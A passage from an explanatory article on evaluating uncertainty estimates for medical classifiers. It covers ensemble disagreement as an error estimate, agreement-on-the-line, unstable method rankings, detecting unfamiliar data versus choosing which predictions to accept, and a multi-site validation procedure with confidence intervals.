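Now suppose the votes are calibrated, meaning that class $k$ is correct with probability $v_k$. A randomly picked network predicts class $k$ with probability $v_k$ and is then wrong with probability $1-v_k$. Its overall chance of error is

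$$\sum_k v_k (1-v_k) = 1 - \sum_k v_k^2 ,$$

the same as the disagreement. If 80% of networks vote "dog" and 20% vote "cat", both quantities are 0.32. Jiang and colleagues showed that the votes don't have to be calibrated for each input. It is enough that, among all pairs of an input and a class with a vote share of 0.8, the class is correct 80% of the time, and likewise for other shares.

In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) used the rate at which pairs of networks agree to estimate accuracy under distribution shift. Across many networks, accuracy on shifted data often has a linear relationship with accuracy on familiar data, once both are transformed with the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, $\Phi^{-1}$. When this relationship held, they found that agreement rates followed nearly the same line. A developer can therefore fit the line to agreement rates,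 which need no labels, and use it to estimate a network's accuracy on shifted data from its known accuracy on familiar data.

Suppose one pair of networks agrees on 90% of cases at home and 73% at the new hospital, and another pair on 95% and 82%. The line through these points is approximately

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new}) = 0.8\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{home}) - 0.4 .$$

A network with 92% accuracy at its home hospital has a predicted accuracy of about 77% at the new one. A real application would use many more pairs. This pattern in neural networks is empirical, and no theorem guarantees that it will hold at the next hospital.

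In *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, Kirsch and Gal (2022) simplified Jiang and colleagues' proof and agreed that the equality between disagreement and error rate follows from calibration. But they found that an ensemble's calibration can get worse as disagreement increases, which is just when someone would want to use disagreement to estimate the error rate. Checking calibration at the new site requires labels, which could be used to measure accuracy directly.

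The estimate fails most clearly when the networks are wrong together. Suppose they split evenly between the correct class and a wrong one on 10% of cases, and agree unanimously on the rest but are wrong on 20% of those. The disagreement rate is 5%, but the true error rate is 23%. Networks that all learned the same misleading texture would produce this result. The estimate would also miss a change in what the labels mean.

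Even a good estimate of accuracy gives only the overall error rate, $e$, but a hospital also needs the error rate among accepted cases. Measuring the networks' disagreement on those cases doesn't give that rate if the threshold rejects cases on which the networks disagree. The accepted cases then have little disagreement, so the estimated error rate would be low whether or not the predictions were right.

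### Rankings that reverse with more training data

In *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested how well a result such as dropout beating an ensemble on one dataset holds when training data are scarce. They trained six methods, including dropout and deep ensembles but not the Laplace approximation, on 30 to 500 examples from five regression datasets. For each training size, they drew 50 random training sets and scored every method on the same test data.

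The score compares the whole predicted distribution with the true value. The probability that dropout's average score is better than the ensemble's was calculated from the 50 results. A probability near 1 favours dropout, one near 0 favours the ensemble, and 0.5 means the data favour neither.

| Dataset | 30 examples | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
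| Energy use of buildings | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.02 | – |
| Strength of concrete | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Robot arm (Kin8nm) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Yacht resistance | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.00 | – | – |

On the building data, dropout is clearly better than the ensemble with 50 examples and clearly worse with 200. On the yacht data, the ensemble is better throughout. A developer with only one of these datasets could confidently draw a conclusion that does not hold for the other.

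A single experiment may also fail to reproduce the average ranking, even when that ranking is nearly certain. With 50 examples of the synthetic data, dropout was almost certainly better on average, but Zhan and colleagues estimate that it would perform better in only 72% of new experiments. A developer who trained each method once would therefore pick the method that is worse on average more than a quarter of the time.

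These tests used small networks, and the test data came from the same source as the training data. Zhan and colleagues leave open whether the same is true of classification. The large photograph benchmarks had far more training data, so their rankings should depend less on which examples were drawn, but medical datasets are often closer in size to those in the table.

### Detecting unfamiliar data and avoiding errors

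The best method for recognising unfamiliar inputs is not necessarily the best for deciding which predictions to accept. Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025) show this with fetal ultrasound images in *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*. Their main classifier identified which of four body parts an image showed. They also trained networks to predict the scanner model, the type of image or the mother's body-mass group, and tested whether these networks' uncertainty was useful for the main task.

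The study used eight uncertainty methods, including dropout and a lightweight ensemble with several output heads on one network. Each method was trained on each task from five random starts, giving 160 networks. The external images came from two sources, one with scanners similar to those at the home site and one with less advanced scanners in Africa. Accuracy on the main task fell on images from the first source and fell further on those from the African source.

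With almost every method, the networks trained to recognise scanners were best at separating external images from familiar ones. But when the main classifier used these networks' uncertainty to decide which predictions to withhold, it generally made more errors on the remaining images than when it used the uncertainty of networks trained on its own task. Scanner networks respond to texture and noise, which can change without causing the main classifier to make errors. In the four-hospital example, this would produce the pointless rejections at D.

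Wong and colleagues conclude that the choice of method should depend on its purpose. A system that alerts developers to changed data should use the best detector of unfamiliar images. A system that refers uncertain cases to doctors should use the uncertainty estimate that leaves the fewest errors among the cases it doesn't refer.

*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) explains why detecting unfamiliar data and deciding which predictions to accept are conflicting purposes even in theory. The ideal score for detecting unfamiliar data is the ratio $p_{\text{new}}(x)/p_{\text{old}}(x)$, which measures how much more common an input is in the new data than in the old. This ratio does not depend on whether the classifier is right. The ideal score for deciding which predictions to accept is the probability that the prediction is wrong.

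A third quantity, called regret, is the part of the chance of error that a perfect predictor would avoid. Suppose experts label an ambiguous image "cat" 60% of the time and "dog" 40% of the time. A network that answers "dog" is wrong with probability 0.6. The best answer, "cat", would be wrong with probability 0.4, so the regret is 0.2. Epistemic measures such as mutual information are meant to estimate regret, but someone deciding whether to check the prediction cares about the full 0.6 chance of error.

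Paplhám and colleagues measured regret on images that many people had labelled, including a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with about 50 labels per image. They ranked 14 methods, including dropout, deep ensembles and the last-layer Laplace approximation, by their epistemic estimates. They then compared the rankings from different tasks using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

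| Ranking compared with the regret ranking on CIFAR-10 | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Regret again, with a different random start | 0.93 |
| Deciding which predictions to accept | 0.96 |
| Detecting CIFAR-100 images | 0.18 |
| Detecting more distant images | 0.04 |
| Choosing images to label | 0.18 |

Since the regret ranking was stable across random starts, chance does not explain the disagreement between tasks. The regret ranking nearly matched the ranking from the accept-or-reject test but was almost unrelated to the ranking from the test of unfamiliar images. These correlations depend on the dataset and on how errors are scored. For example, in estimating people's apparent age from photographs, the correlation between regret and the detection of unfamiliar images was 0.64 when those images resembled the familiar ones and 0.47 when they were very different.

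The accept-or-reject test used familiar images, so it doesn't show which method keeps accepted errors lowest after a shift. It also doesn't settle whether to threshold total or epistemic uncertainty. Total uncertainty is the right choice in theory because it covers every source of error, but this assumes the true chance of error is known, and a shifted classifier may estimate it badly. On the electrocardiograms from other hospitals, the ensemble's variance separated errors better than its total uncertainty did. Combining the two estimates may not help much. On the two datasets where Paplhám and colleagues could best test this, the best weighted sum came only 4% and 9% closer to the ideal trade-off than the better single estimate.

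### A test procedure

Very few published medical classifiers have documented tests of this kind. Marconi and Cabitza (2025), in *Show and tell*, searched nine leading medical informatics journals for machine learning papers published from 2010 to 2023. Of the 6,459 they found, 239 (3.7%) mentioned external validation in the title, abstract or keywords, 17 mentioned uncertainty quantification or a similar term, and only one mentioned both. The search would have missed papers that used other words, such as "Monte Carlo dropout", so the true numbers are probably higher. External validation is becoming more common: 232 of the 239 papers appeared in the last five years of the period.

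The evidence above suggests the following procedure for a classifier that refers uncertain cases to doctors:

1. Check that labels, units and the definition of an error are the same at every site. Examine a sample of cases from each class by hand to catch mismatched labels.
2. Train each method several times from different random starts. Train a single network with the same design, data and settings as a baseline. Report the spread between runs as well as the average.
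3. Choose the dropout rate, the prior precision, the temperature and the rejection threshold on data from the home hospital, using cases that the networks were not trained on. Before looking at any external results, write down the highest accepted error rate and rejection rate that the hospital would tolerate.
4. Apply everything unchanged at several external sites and report each site separately. In the four-hospital example, a test at B alone would have approved the classifier and a test at C alone would have ruled it out. Pooling the sites would hide the difference.
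5. For each site, report accuracy, a signed calibration error, average total and epistemic uncertainty, the rejection rate, the accepted error rate and the share of errors rejected. Break the results down by class where there are enough cases.
6. Compare each method with the single network at the same rejection rate. If the single network's entropy leaves no more errors among the accepted cases, the extra predictions have added nothing to this decision.
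7. Give a 95% interval for every rate. If patients contribute several recordings each, calculate the intervals by resampling patients, since recordings from one patient tend to be right or wrong together.

Small external sets can't establish that a threshold is safe. If 4 of 100 accepted predictions are wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the accepted error rate runs from 1.6% to 9.8%. If 22 of 550 are wrong, the observed rate is still 4%, but the upper end of the interval falls just below 6%. At that observed rate, a hospital that tolerates at most 6% would need about 550 accepted cases, and a larger set overall because some cases will be rejected.

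Marconi and Cabitza suggest treating a model as externally valid if its performance stays stable, judged by hypothesis tests or confidence intervals. Intervals are safer, because a test can miss a difference when there is too little data. Suppose 8 of 100 accepted predictions are wrong at a new site, compared with 34 of 850 at the original site. The error rate has doubled, but the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level. A better criterion is that the upper end of the confidence interval lies below the limit the hospital set in advance.

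Checking has to continue after deployment, since scanners, patients and labelling habits change. Staff can monitor the rejection rate daily because it needs no labels. They also need to label a random sample of accepted cases regularly, because the rejection rate would barely change at a hospital like C.
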